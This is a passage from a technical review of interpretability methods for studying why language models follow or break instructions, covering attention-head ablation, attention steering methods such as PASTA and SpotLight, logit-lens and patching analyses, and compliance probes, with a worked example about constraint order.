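A coding error can make a test meaningless. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program that was meant to disable, or ablate, one attention head of GPT-2 at a time. The program set part of the attention layer's output to zero after the output matrix had already mixed the heads together, so it removed part of every head's contribution. When Huang compared it with a corrected version on a simple copying task, the correlation between the two sets of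 head effects was 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

Pass-or-fail scores can also hide an effect. GPT-2 scored 99.5% on the copying task and 0% on an arithmetic task. Accuracy of 0% can't fall any further, and near 100% the model can become much less confident without changing its answer. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer. Similarly, if a model almost always obeys an instruction to answer in French, the probability of a French first word may fall from 0.99 to 0.70 while compliance stays at 100%.

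Huang then chose the top five heads on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Disabling one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, which multiplies the probability by about 0.66. The average was 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for other heads in the same layers. The chosen heads clearly mattered for copying, but they may not be specific to it. Disabling them affected copying more than arithmetic, but this gap was not significantly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker in a larger run (p = 0.274). Similarly, if removing certain heads stops a model from writing in French, those heads may be needed for writing any coherent text.

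Compensation causes the opposite error, making an important component look unimportant. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that if two components do the same job, removing either one alone may have little effect, while removing both does serious damage. Later components can also make up for a missing one.

Gandikota and colleagues identified 32 heads that, at the colon, read the requested letter from the image. Blocking those heads from the image still left 88.2% of answers correct, because tokens earlier in the prompt had already read the letter and the colon could get it from them. Blocking only those earlier tokens from the image left 96.4% correct, but blocking both routes left 2.6%.

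A weak effect from blocking a path can also mean that the path is present but outweighed by another. Khan and colleagues trained a version of their encoder on examples with shuffled names, after which it followed a misplaced name in only about 11% of cases. Blocking the route from the names lowered this by a few percentage points. Blocking the route from the descriptions instead raised it to 56% to 58%, which suggests that training had not removed the route from the names.

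Finally, an intervention can put a model into a state that never occurs in normal use, as may have happened with the Qwen models. Setting a head's output to zero can do this. Kadem and Zheng describe a milder alternative, replacing the output with its average over many texts. For the French constraint, a researcher could copy in vectors from a run where a neutral sentence of the same length replaces the constraint. The researcher should also check that the model still describes a bicycle and follows the other two constraints. If it starts using commas as well as answering in English, the intervention has probably damaged more than its access to the French instruction.

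## Raising attention to an instruction

Blocking attention shows whether an answer depends on a constraint. Attention steering instead gives a chosen span more weight while the model writes, to test whether compliance improves. Split-softmax does this for system prompts. Three other methods add a number to attention scores before the softmax, and they often improve compliance. This improvement does not by itself show that models break instructions because they attend to them too little.

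### Three rules for changing the scores

Adding log *F* to a token's score multiplies its unnormalised weight by *F*. If a span holds mass *m* in some head and every token in it gets this boost, the new mass is

$$m' = \frac{Fm}{Fm + 1 - m}$$

If a constraint has 5% of the attention mass and *F* is 6, its 5 parts in 100 become 30 and the other 95 stay the same. Its new share is 30/125, or 24%. The share grows less than sixfold because the total also grows.

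PASTA, which Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, lowers everything outside the span:

$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + \log \alpha \quad \text{for tokens outside the span}$$

Zhang and colleagues set α = 0.01, so tokens outside the instruction keep a hundredth of their unnormalised weight. This is equivalent to *F* = 100 and raises a 5% share of attention to 84%. *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024) likewise writes the rule as a constant bias before the softmax. PASTA applies the rule only in selected heads. To choose them, Zhang and colleagues steered one head at a time on about 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and kept the heads that ranked near the top on all of them.

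Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, let the user set a target share ψ instead. Wherever the span's mass is below the target, their method, SpotLight, applies

$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + \log \frac{\psi}{m} \quad \text{for tokens in the span}$$

in every head. This rule does not reach its target, as their own proof shows. Substituting *F* = ψ/*m* gives a new share of ψ/(1 + ψ − *m*). With a 30% target, a 5% share gets a factor of 6 and ends at 24%. Reaching 30% would take a factor of ψ(1 − *m*)/(*m*(1 − ψ)), or about 8.1.

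InstABoost, from Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, adds the same constant in every head:

$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + B \quad \text{for tokens in the span}$$

so that *F* = *e*ᴮ. They tuned this factor between 1 and 20. The three rules treat attentive and inattentive heads very differently:

| Share before steering | PASTA, α = 0.01 | SpotLight, 30% target | InstABoost, factor 6 |
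|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 23% | 6% |
| 5% | 84% | 24% | 24% |
| 20% | 96% | 27% | 60% |
| 40% | 99% | 40% | 80% |

SpotLight makes heads more alike, while InstABoost hardly changes heads that gave the span little or no attention. Guardieiro and colleagues give this as their reason for not selecting heads.

### How much compliance improves

Zhang and colleagues tested PASTA on two older models, LLaMA-7B and GPT-J. One task was to read a short biography and return the person's occupation in JSON. Steering attention towards the instruction raised the share of valid JSON from 60.0% to 96.6% for LLaMA-7B and from 28.8% to 91.5% for GPT-J. A second task was to replace "she" and "he" with "they", and steering raised the success rate from 71.8% to 96.4% for LLaMA-7B and from 39.9% to 93.0% for GPT-J.

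After steering, though, only 20% of GPT-J's valid JSON contained the right occupation, down from 87%. The share of all answers that were valid JSON and named the right occupation fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. With three worked examples in the prompt and no steering, GPT-J produced valid JSON 84.2% of the time and a correct answer 72.7% of the time.

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using a target of 10%. On IFEval, the share of prompts with every constraint satisfied rose by 5 to 11 points in each model, while PASTA changed it by 3 points or less in either direction. On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, Llama 3.1 8B's exact-match score rose from 54% to 59%, but they had steered attention towards the two facts needed for the answer, a hint that an ordinary user could not supply.

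The IFEval baselines reported for SpotLight are surprisingly low. Llama 3.1 8B scores 42% without steering and 51% with it. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, measured 73.5% for the same model without steering, even with slightly stricter scoring. Both teams had rewritten the prompts to separate the task from the instructions, but this lowered Kang and Kim's score by less than a point. Something else in the SpotLight set-up probably reduced compliance, and steering may have partly compensated for it.

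Guardieiro and colleagues compared all three methods on Llama-3-8B. The persona tests told the model to answer as if it were seeking power or wealth, and the emotion tests told it to express one of six emotions. These are the success rates in percent:

| Tests | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 86.0 | 88.5 | 79.0 | 92.5 |
| Emotion | 69.3 | 82.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
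| Respectful completions | 64.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Question answering | 62.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.5 |

Steering helped most with emotion. It did not help with question answering, where the instruction was essentially to give the correct answer, so attending to it more could hardly give the model any useful information. The differences in the last two rows are within the margins of error.

### When the boost is too strong

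Kang and Kim reran PASTA and SpotLight on Llama-3.1-8B, using IFEval and school maths problems that the model had to answer in a fixed JSON format. Their own method, DIRECTER, multiplies the instruction's key vectors by 100. At each step, it takes the steered model's most likely token and checks that token's probability in the unsteered model. If this is less than half the probability of the unsteered model's own most likely token, DIRECTER steers fewer layers or none.

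| Method | IFEval, all constraints met | Correct format | Correct maths answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 73.5 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| No steering, worked examples in the prompt | 74.8 | 98.9 | 87.1 |
| PASTA, α = 0.01 | 66.7 | 99.2 | 48.1 |
| PASTA, α = 0.1 | 76.5 | 98.9 | 62.7 |
| SpotLight, 30% target | 59.7 | 98.8 | 38.0 |
| SpotLight, 10% target | 76.3 | 95.4 | 78.7 |
| DIRECTER | 78.8 | 99.1 | 86.9 |

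At the stronger settings, the model nearly always produced the right format but got more than half the maths wrong. The weaker settings did better, and the main tests by Venkateswaran and Contractor used a target of 10%. The comparison may understate how well both methods work, because Kang and Kim had to write their own version of SpotLight and chose PASTA's heads using about ten examples per benchmark. Still, worked examples alone matched the best steering method on the maths task.

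In Guardieiro and colleagues' tests, strong steering with SpotLight made answers drift off the question. Asked to define art while feeling sad, the model gave a sad definition of art with a 20% target, but only described its sadness with a 40% target. InstABoost kept to the question even with a factor of 19. These settings are not equally strong, because a factor of 19 raises a 1% share of attention only to 16%, while a 40% target raises it to 29%. Both methods also reduced fluency. On a scale from 0 to 2, answers to the sadness prompts scored 1.82 with the instruction alone, 1.48 with InstABoost and 1.04 with SpotLight.

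Differences in steering strength may also explain why two studies disagree about whether to steer every head. Zhang and colleagues found that steering every head of LLaMA-7B was worse than not steering, but Venkateswaran and Contractor got their best results by steering all heads. Zhang and colleagues' method, PASTA, multiplies the span's relative weight by 100 in each head it steers, while a 10% target usually requires a far smaller factor.

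### A theory of competing rules

Guardieiro and colleagues explain both the gains and the damage with a simplified model that treats a transformer layer as a set of if-then rules that add facts to a running state. Some rules come from the instruction and the others from the rest of the prompt. At each step, the layer divides its attention among the rules whose conditions hold and adds each rule's conclusion to the state in proportion to that rule's attention weight.

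If *m* instruction rules and *k* competing rules apply, a boost of *B* gives them these weights:

$$\text{each instruction rule: } \frac{e^B}{m e^B + k}, \qquad \text{each competing rule: } \frac{1}{m e^B + k}$$

A competing rule must then be (*meᴮ* + *k*)/(*m* + *k*) times as strong as before to erase an established fact or insert an unsupported one. With one instruction rule (*m* = 1), four competing rules (*k* = 4) and *eᴮ* = 6, that factor is 10/5 = 2. With 99 competing rules, it is only 1.05. The model's record of its own earlier states also counts as competing rules, so the protection weakens as the computation goes on.

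Raising attention to one instruction reduces the weight on other useful instructions by the same factor as the rest of the prompt. In the bicycle prompt, boosting "write in French" makes English text less likely to cause an English answer, but it also weakens the request for a bicycle. If the boost is too large, that request no longer affects the answer, which is consistent with the sad answers that left out art.

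The proofs assume that every applicable rule gets the same attention score before the boost, that other rules score lower by more than *B*, and that each fact is either true or false. Guardieiro and colleagues checked the predictions on a model trained to solve small logic problems. They appended text designed to make the model forget a fact or ignore a rule, and repeated that text until it worked. Larger boosts required more repetitions. Accuracy on ordinary problems fell only from 99.6% to 99.3% at *B* = 2.5, which multiplies the boosted attention weights by about 12 before normalization.

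The theory can't explain constraint order, however. If all applicable rules have the same score wherever they stand, A-B-C and C-B-A give identical results.

### A lever is not a diagnosis

If boosting attention to "write in French" makes a model write in French more often, then attention affects compliance, but the model was not necessarily attending to the instruction too little before. Suppose the French constraint gets 10% of a head's attention weight in both orders, but its value vectors carry only half as much information about French in C-B-A. Its contribution then falls from 0.10 to 0.05. Doubling the weight to 20% restores the contribution and compliance recovers, even though the change in the value vectors caused the drop.

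SpotLight makes this mistake easy because Venkateswaran and Contractor call any share of attention below the target a deficit, and the researcher picks the target. A real deficit would be a shortfall relative to the attention that the same constraint receives when the model follows it.

A boost may also help for reasons unrelated to the instruction. When Kang and Kim applied DIRECTER to randomly chosen prompt tokens, average accuracy on IFEval rose from 77.5% to 79.2%, compared with 81.8% when they applied it to the instruction. Boosting random tokens therefore produced about 40% of the gain, although the estimate is noisy and some of those tokens may have belonged to the instruction. DIRECTER also does not cleanly test the effect of raising attention, because multiplying a key by 100 multiplies its score by 100, which raises positive scores but lowers negative ones.

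### Steering under every order

A better test would steer attention under all six orders of the bicycle constraints and measure whether the gap in compliance closes. The choice of steering rule matters because some rules widen the difference in attention between orders. Suppose the French constraint has 14% of a head's attention in A-B-C and 5% in C-B-A. A constant factor of 6 raises these shares to 49% and 24%, so the difference grows from 9 points to 25. SpotLight's rule with a 30% target gives 26% and 24%, and the corrected factor would make them equal.

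Each constraint also needs to be marked as its own span. Venkateswaran and Contractor marked the whole list of instructions as one span, so the boost doesn't change the proportions of attention between constraints within a head. If the comma rule gets a third as much attention as the French constraint before the boost, it still does afterwards.

As a control, the researcher would give the same extra attention mass to a neutral sentence in every order. Suppose the model follows the French constraint 90% of the time in A-B-C and 70% in C-B-A. If equalising attention to the constraint changes these rates to 91% and 87%, while boosting the neutral sentence changes them to 88% and 69%, attention to the constraint accounts for most of the gap. If both boosts close the gap equally, the improvement comes from disturbing the attention pattern, regardless of which sentence receives the extra attention.

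None of the steering studies discussed here ran this test on constraint order. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with wording, steering under three versions of the same instruction. These are the success rates for the worst and best wordings:

| Model and task | No steering | Gap | PASTA | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, JSON | 36.0 to 60.0 | 24.0 | 87.4 to 97.1 | 9.7 |
| LLaMA-7B, pronouns | 49.2 to 82.3 | 33.1 | 89.0 to 96.4 | 7.4 |
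| GPT-J, JSON | 25.4 to 63.3 | 37.9 | 54.1 to 91.5 | 37.4 |
| GPT-J, pronouns | 39.9 to 76.0 | 36.1 | 93.0 to 94.8 | 1.8 |

The gap in success rate between the best and worst wordings shrank a lot in three of the four cases and only slightly for GPT-J on JSON, but success rates near 100% can't differ by much. Comparing successes per failure reduces this problem. By this measure, the difference between wordings grew for LLaMA-7B on JSON, where the best wording had 2.7 times as many successes per failure as the worst before steering and 4.8 times as many afterwards. On the pronoun task, the difference shrank in both models, and by a large amount for GPT-J.

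Venkateswaran and Contractor's test on conversations is more suggestive. They gave five instructions at the start, followed by five requests over five turns. Over the conversation, accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% without steering and 9.3% with SpotLight. With a 10% target, SpotLight raises every head that would have fallen below that share of attention to between 9.1% and 10% at every turn, which comes close to holding attention constant. This supports the idea that falling attention contributes to instruction drift. But the test didn't include a boost to an irrelevant span as a control, so SpotLight may only be offsetting some other cause, such as the model's imitation of its own earlier replies.

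In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how the position of an answer among 30 passages affects accuracy. Their method, SEKA, edits the keys of chosen tokens along directions that separate relevant from irrelevant text. In Qwen3 models, steering towards the middle passages turned the usual dip in accuracy there into a peak, or roughly flattened the curve when the number of heads was well chosen. Steering towards all passages equally did not remove the dip, and sometimes deepened it slightly. A targeted boost can therefore reduce a position effect that a uniform boost does not, but it can also easily overcorrect. Li, Niu and colleagues did not set the size of the boost based on how much attention the passages at either end receive.

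Kang and Kim tested steering with the instruction before the task and after it, which is the comparison needed for that layout, but they published only the average over their four templates.

### Repeating, marking or moving the instruction

Anyone can repeat an instruction, including users of closed models. In the conversations Venkateswaran and Contractor tested, repeating the instructions at every turn cut the loss of accuracy from about 20% to about 5%. Adding SpotLight improved compliance further. *MMMT-IF* also reports a 22-point gain from repeating earlier instructions, so repetition is a strong remedy in long conversations.

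Repetition does less for a single question, especially if the model can reason first. *Replay Before You Reply* (November 2026) repeated the question for Qwen2.5-32B on five benchmarks. Average accuracy rose by 3.09 points when the prompt asked for a direct answer and by 0.67 points with default prompts. *PARTREP* (2026) reports that repeating the full prompt gave Qwen 2.5-3B an average gain of about 1.6 points but lowered its scores on two of the benchmarks. Repeating only selected tokens gave nearly the same average gain without those losses. Both papers measured answer accuracy, not compliance with constraints.

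Marking the instruction with asterisks has become more useful since 2023, when it cut LLaMA-7B's valid JSON from 60.0% to 18.6%. In Li, Niu and colleagues' pronoun test, asterisks raised Gemma3-12B's score from 93.9 to 95.8, while PASTA lowered it to 68.5. But in Kang and Kim's tests, asterisks helped Llama-3.1-8B on IFEval but slightly hurt three Qwen models.

There is less evidence about moving an instruction. Venkateswaran and Contractor gave models a list of topics that determined when they should decline. Two models complied more often when the list came before the user's request than after it, and SpotLight helped in both positions. McMillan, by contrast, found no significant effect of moving an instruction within a coding agent's configuration file.

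Leviathan and colleagues also found that repetition did not lengthen the output or the wait. On Qwen3-8B, Li, Niu and colleagues found that PASTA raised the time per prompt from 0.55 to 1.58 seconds, while SEKA added only 0.03 seconds.

Repetition is an even more ambiguous diagnostic than steering, because a second copy changes several things at once. A researcher studying constraint order could at least give every constraint the same average position by writing the list forwards and then backwards, as A-B-C-C-B-A. If compliance still differs between this prompt and C-B-A-A-B-C, average position cannot be the reason.

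## Looking beyond attention weights

A model can give the French constraint the same attention mass in A-B-C and C-B-A and still follow it less often in C-B-A. The cause would then lie in a part of the computation that attention weights don't measure. In Rana's study of forbidden words, attention differs little between failures and successes, but other measurements distinguish them.

### A forbidden word

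Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B on 2,500 prompts that call for one obvious word, such as "The capital of France is", and told the model not to use that word. The model used the forbidden word in 9% of samples when the word's prior probability (its probability without the ban) was below 0.2, and in 46% when it was 0.8 or higher.

An unadjusted comparison of failures with successes therefore partly compares likely words with unlikely ones. To reduce this problem, Rana compared attention among prompts with similar prior probabilities. When the prior probability was above 0.8, the forbidden word received 20.5% of the attention within the instruction in failures and 20.0% in successes, while "do not" received about 14% in both.

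Rana nevertheless attributes 87.5% of 504 failures to priming, in which mentioning a word makes the model more likely to say it. A failure counted as priming if the model attended more to the word than to "do not", or if the ban had raised the word's probability. But on average the model also attended more to the word than to "do not" when it succeeded, so this attention sign may do little to distinguish failures from successes. For example, if a quarter of all prompts failed and the sign appeared in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, seeing it would lower the estimated chance of failure from 25% to about 24.4%, and not seeing it would raise the chance to about 32%.

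Attention may still play some role, since averages like Rana's can hide a change in a few heads. Rana advises users not to name the forbidden word but did not test any other wording.

### Reading the prediction layer by layer

Rana's other measurements place the difference between failures and successes in the late layers, and largely in the output of the feed-forward parts. One of them is the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer:

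$$p^{(\ell)}(\text{word}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, h^{(\ell)}\big)_{\text{word}}$$

Here *h* is the residual stream vector after layer ℓ, and *W*ᵤ is the matrix that normally turns the final layer's vector into vocabulary scores. The result estimates what the model would predict if it stopped at layer ℓ. This is possible because each layer adds its output to the same running sum, as Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of interpretability methods.

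The forbidden word's probability stayed below 0.0001 through layer 20, then rose steeply from layer 21 to layer 27, the model's last. At that final layer, the ban had lowered the probability from 0.30 to 0.08 in successes, but only from 0.71 to 0.66 in failures.

Part of that contrast is true by definition, because a model is more likely to output the forbidden word when that word has stayed probable. The near-zero values in early layers don't show that the instruction had no effect there. The logit lens applies the output matrix, which is suited to vectors from the last layer, so it can miss information that earlier layers hold in another form.

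Component attribution splits each layer's effect into two steps. Rana calculated the word's probability before the layer, after adding its attention output, and after adding its feed-forward output. These are the average changes in the last layer:

| | Attention | Feed-forward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | −0.048 | +0.097 | +0.049 |
| Failures | −0.132 | +0.386 | +0.254 |

In failures, attention pushed harder against the forbidden word, but the feed-forward part pushed nearly four times as hard towards it. Some of this difference may come from measuring contributions as changes in probability. Adding 1 to a word's log-odds raises a probability of 0.02 to 0.05, but raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73. The same push therefore looks larger in failures, where the word starts out more probable. Measuring contributions in log-odds would avoid this.

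Only attention can carry the ban to the position where the model answers, so even a large difference in feed-forward output may originate in attention. A stronger feed-forward push towards "Paris" could mean that the question prompts "Paris" more strongly, or that attention delivered a weaker version of the ban. Component attribution shows where the model writes the difference into the residual stream, but the cause may be earlier in the computation.

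Rana also used patching, copying the residual stream from a run without the ban into a run with it, one layer at a time. Patching at layers 0 to 22 lowered the forbidden word's probability by up to about 0.22, while patching at layers 24 to 27 raised it by 0.03 to 0.07. Rana took this as proof that the late layers cause the failures.

The result in layer 27 proves very little, however, because only the output step follows it, so copying in that layer's vector reproduces the prediction made without the ban, whatever caused the failure. A patch a few layers earlier also carries over a nearly finished prediction. The early-layer results are puzzling, since patching in vectors from a run where the word was more likely made it less likely. Perhaps those vectors did not work properly in a different prompt. Replacing only the feed-forward output of one layer would be a more direct test.

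One of Rana's examples, about Brazil's currency, is also arithmetically impossible. The paper reports that the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.92, leaving 0.82, which would require a starting probability of 1.74.

The study covers one model and one-word answers. Because the ban always comes before the question, the study gives no direct evidence about constraint order. Each answer also involves essentially one choice, whereas a description of a bicycle has hundreds of places where a comma could go.

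### What the value vectors carry

Two heads can attend to the same token and write opposite information into the residual stream. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. They asked the model to answer yes or no to whether a banana is yellow, and then to whether it is red.

In both cases, some heads attended from the colour back to "banana". One group attended strongly when the colour fitted and added information that the statement was plausible. Another attended when the colour clashed and added information that the statement was wrong. A heat map averaged over heads could look much the same in both cases. When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" in the vectors these heads use to compute their queries, the two groups swapped roles and the answer changed from "Yes"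 to "No".

A competing signal inside a vector can also override an instruction, however much attention the model gives the instruction. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies robot-control models that often pick up a familiar object instead of the one the user asked for. In these models, image tokens attend to the instruction in a separate step, so the instruction doesn't compete with image tokens for attention mass.

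To isolate the instruction's effect, Ji and colleagues used the same scene with two instructions, one asking for object A and the other for object B. They recorded how the vectors at each object changed:

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(x_A^{\text{ask A}} - x_A^{\text{ask B}}) - (x_B^{\text{ask A}} - x_B^{\text{ask B}})\Big]$$

Subtracting an object's vector under one instruction from its vector under the other removes the object's appearance and any habitual preference for it, provided that these stay the same under both instructions. This leaves the signal that marks an object as the requested one.

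Strengthening this signal raised one model's success rate from 3.8% to 53.0% on tasks that required picking up an object. Moving the signal associated with the habitual choice to the requested object raised it to 50.8%. These results are good evidence that the model had registered the request but a competing signal outweighed it. They don't show that language models fail in the same way, though Rana's results suggest a similar competition between a ban and a likely word.

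### Instructions already copied into later tokens

Low attention to an instruction can be harmless if the answer gets its content from later tokens. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) compares two layouts of questions about images, using attention measurements, the logit lens and attention knockout. On its main benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B answered every question correctly in 27.0% of question groups when the question came before the image and in 35.1% when it came after.

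The answer's attention to the question peaked at 0.068 with the question first and 0.148 with the question last. In the logit lens, the correct answer's final probability was 0.14 in the first layout and 0.85 in the second. But these figures come from 150 questions that the researchers selected because the model got them wrong with the question first and right with it last. This selection guaranteed a large gap in the correct answer's probability and may also have exaggerated the gap in attention.

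The knockout used 250 examples selected without regard to the outcome. The researchers blocked the position that produces the answer from attending to different parts of the prompt, which changed accuracy by these percentage points:

| Answer blocked from | Question first | Question last |
|---|---|---|
| The question | +0.4 | −5.6 |
| The image | −9.6 | 0.0 |
| A random span of the same size | +0.4 | −0.8 |

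In each layout, the answer depended directly on whichever part came last. When the question came first, the image tokens could incorporate its content, and their vectors differed from those in a run on the image alone. Blocking the image did no harm when the question came last, probably because the question's tokens already contained the relevant information from it.

Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that the model reads the question poorly when it comes first. The knockout supports this less strongly than it appears to because, as they acknowledge, it left the indirect routes open. Accuracy in this sample was also 57.6% with the question first and 58.8% with it last, so there was very little difference between layouts to explain.

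In A-B-C, the tokens of "Bonne route" could have the same role as the image, so a drop in the answer's attention to the French constraint might matter less than in C-B-A.

### Why a head attends where it does

A heat map shows that a head attended to "French" but not why. That depends on the query and key vectors, which earlier methods for tracing a model's computation often left unexplained. One such method is the attribution graph, a diagram of how a model produces a single prediction. Its nodes include features, which are directions in the model's vectors that tend to correspond to a recognisable idea, such as "a name follows". Its links show how much each feature raises or lowers the activation of features in later layers.

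Earlier graphs held the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run. A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so fixing the weights makes the output easy to divide among the features in those vectors. If a feature could also change the weights, its contribution would depend on every other score in the softmax, and the contributions would no longer simply add up. The drawback is that these graphs don't explain why the weights have the values they do.

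Kamath and colleagues show what this leaves out with a short text about visiting Aunt Sally. When the word "Aunt" appeared again later in the text, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted "Sally". The earlier graph correctly traced this prediction to the first "Sally" but did not show why the model had attended to that word.

Their new method divides up the attention score before the softmax. If the query position has features *f* with strengths α, and the key position has features *g* with strengths β, the score is

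$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j \alpha_i\, \beta_j\, \big(f_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, g_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

where *W*_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term shows how much one pair of features adds to the score or takes away from it.

Suppose that, just before the first word of the bicycle description, a query feature for "choose a language" has strength 1. The French constraint has a key feature for "language request" with strength 2 and one for "first item in a list" with strength 1. If the matrix assigns 1.5 and 0.5 to the query feature's pairings with these key features, the pairings contribute 3 and 0.5, for a score of 3.5. In C-B-A, the constraint is no longer first in the list, so the second contribution disappears. Leaving aside scaling and positional encoding, the score falls to 3.0 and the unnormalised weight to 61% of its previous value. This would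 show that the head responded less because the constraint was no longer first in the list, although the language request was as strong as before.

The method also measures how much each head contributes to a link in the graph. That contribution depends on the strengths of the source and target features, the attention weight, and how well the information the head carries matches the target feature.

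For the second "Aunt", the important heads combined a general search for names with a search for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle feature from the key at "Sally" in 3% to 10% of all heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead. They needed to change fewer than half as many heads when they held the other heads' attention fixed, which suggests that other heads normally compensate for the loss.

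These tests support the explanation of the selected examples, but the method has two gaps that matter for constraint order. It explains scores rather than attention weights, so a researcher still has to check by hand for competition from other tokens. The basic version also omits the positional information that rotary encoding adds to queries and keys. A researcher could compute each feature pair's contribution at the constraint's distance from the answer in both orders to see how much of the change in score comes from distance and how much from different features.

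### Reading compliance from internal states

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal vector. A linear probe does this using a weighted sum of the vector's entries, with learned weights. In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict, before a model wrote its answer, whether it would comply with its instructions. The probes' AUROC was about 0.74 to 0.88 on new tasks but close to chance (0.5) on new types of instruction.

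Heo and colleagues found that moving the vectors along the probe's direction improved compliance, and that this direction related more to the prompt's phrasing than to the task's difficulty. This makes it a promising place to look for an effect of prompt layout. However, Heo (2025) found in *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* that internal states gave only limited help in judging whether a model had complied, and were inadequate in more complex cases.

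Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, found no general signal of compliance across nine tasks and three small models. A probe trained on all the tasks did worse than most of the probes trained on a single task. The single-task probes often failed on other tasks. Their accuracy was near 50% before the answer began and mostly between 85% and 95% while the model processed the answer. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models monitor constraints while writing instead of planning ahead.

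That conclusion about timing doesn't follow from their data. The researchers took answers from several models and existing text collections and fed them to the model under study. Before an answer begins, the model's vectors cannot depend on whether an answer from another source will comply, so probes at that stage would score near chance even if the model had a detailed plan for its own answer. Later in the answer, a probe might only detect that the text already contains a forbidden word, so high accuracy there is weak evidence of monitoring.

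Probes also need a baseline that uses only the prompt. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models conflicting instructions in the system prompt and the user's message, such as one to answer in JSON and another to answer in plain prose. In Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system prompt in only 10% of these conflicts, a probe predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy on balanced data. A classifier that used only the type of conflict and the style and position of each instruction reached 80%, so the internal vectors improved accuracy by 17 points.

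Steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance with the system prompt only from 13.2% to 15.6%, while steering along the average of four probes, each trained on one type of conflict, raised it to 53.0%. High accuracy therefore did not identify the direction that best controlled the outcome. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, found steering directions without training a probe. They subtracted a model's vectors without an instruction from its vectors with the instruction, then used the difference to improve compliance.

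Information can be present in a model's vectors without influencing its answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, studied questions with an unstated requirement. For example, someone deciding whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash needs to bring the car. Probes distinguished these questions from versions without the requirement with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B.

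They then copied in a vector from a prompt that stated the requirement. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the log-odds of the right answer over the tempting one by 6.4, which multiplies the odds by about 600. In GPT-OSS-20B, the shift was −0.07. However, the probes may have detected differences in wording between the two versions. The patch replaced only the vector at the last prompt token in one layer, so GPT-OSS-20B might use information stored elsewhere.

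### Applying these methods to A-B-C and C-B-A

For the French constraint, all these measurements can start at the prompt's last token, where the model predicts the first word of the description. A useful outcome is the log-odds of a French opening such as "Ce" over an English one such as "This". A researcher should first measure these log-odds without the French constraint, keeping B and C in the same relative order, because "Bonne route" could make French more likely in one order than in the other.

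| Method | What to compare in the two orders | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Log-odds of a French opening after each layer | The layers where the predictions separate |
| Component attribution | Changes in the log-odds from each attention and feed-forward part | The parts that write the difference |
| Instruction signal | Vectors with "write in French" and with "write in Spanish" | A stronger or weaker language request at a given token |
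| Compliance probe | Predictions on new tasks, beyond what constraint type and slot give | Internal information related to compliance |
| Query-key tracing | Feature pairs behind the scores of heads that affect compliance | The reason a head attends more in one order |

The instruction signal can also show which other tokens carry information about the request. If changing "French" to "Spanish" alters the vectors at "Bonne route" in A-B-C, those vectors contain information about the requested language. Blocking attention from the answer to those tokens would then test whether the model uses that information to produce the answer. In C-B-A, the change can't affect those vectors because the language request comes after them.

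Changing the attention weights and the value vectors separately would show which of them accounts for the gap in compliance. The researcher would run C-B-A with the weights from A-B-C, then with the value vectors from A-B-C at the French constraint, and then with both. The values have to come from the same layer and head, but they need no adjustment for the constraint's new position because rotary encoding rotates only queries and keys.

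Suppose compliance is 90% in A-B-C and 70% in C-B-A. If the weights alone raise the C-B-A figure to 74%, the values alone to 82%, and both together to 88%, then most of the gap depends on what the French constraint's vectors contain. The combined gain of 18 points is 2 more than the sum of the separate gains, 4 and 12, so the weights and values also reinforce each other slightly. An analysis of attention weights alone would have accounted for only 4 points of the 20-point gap.
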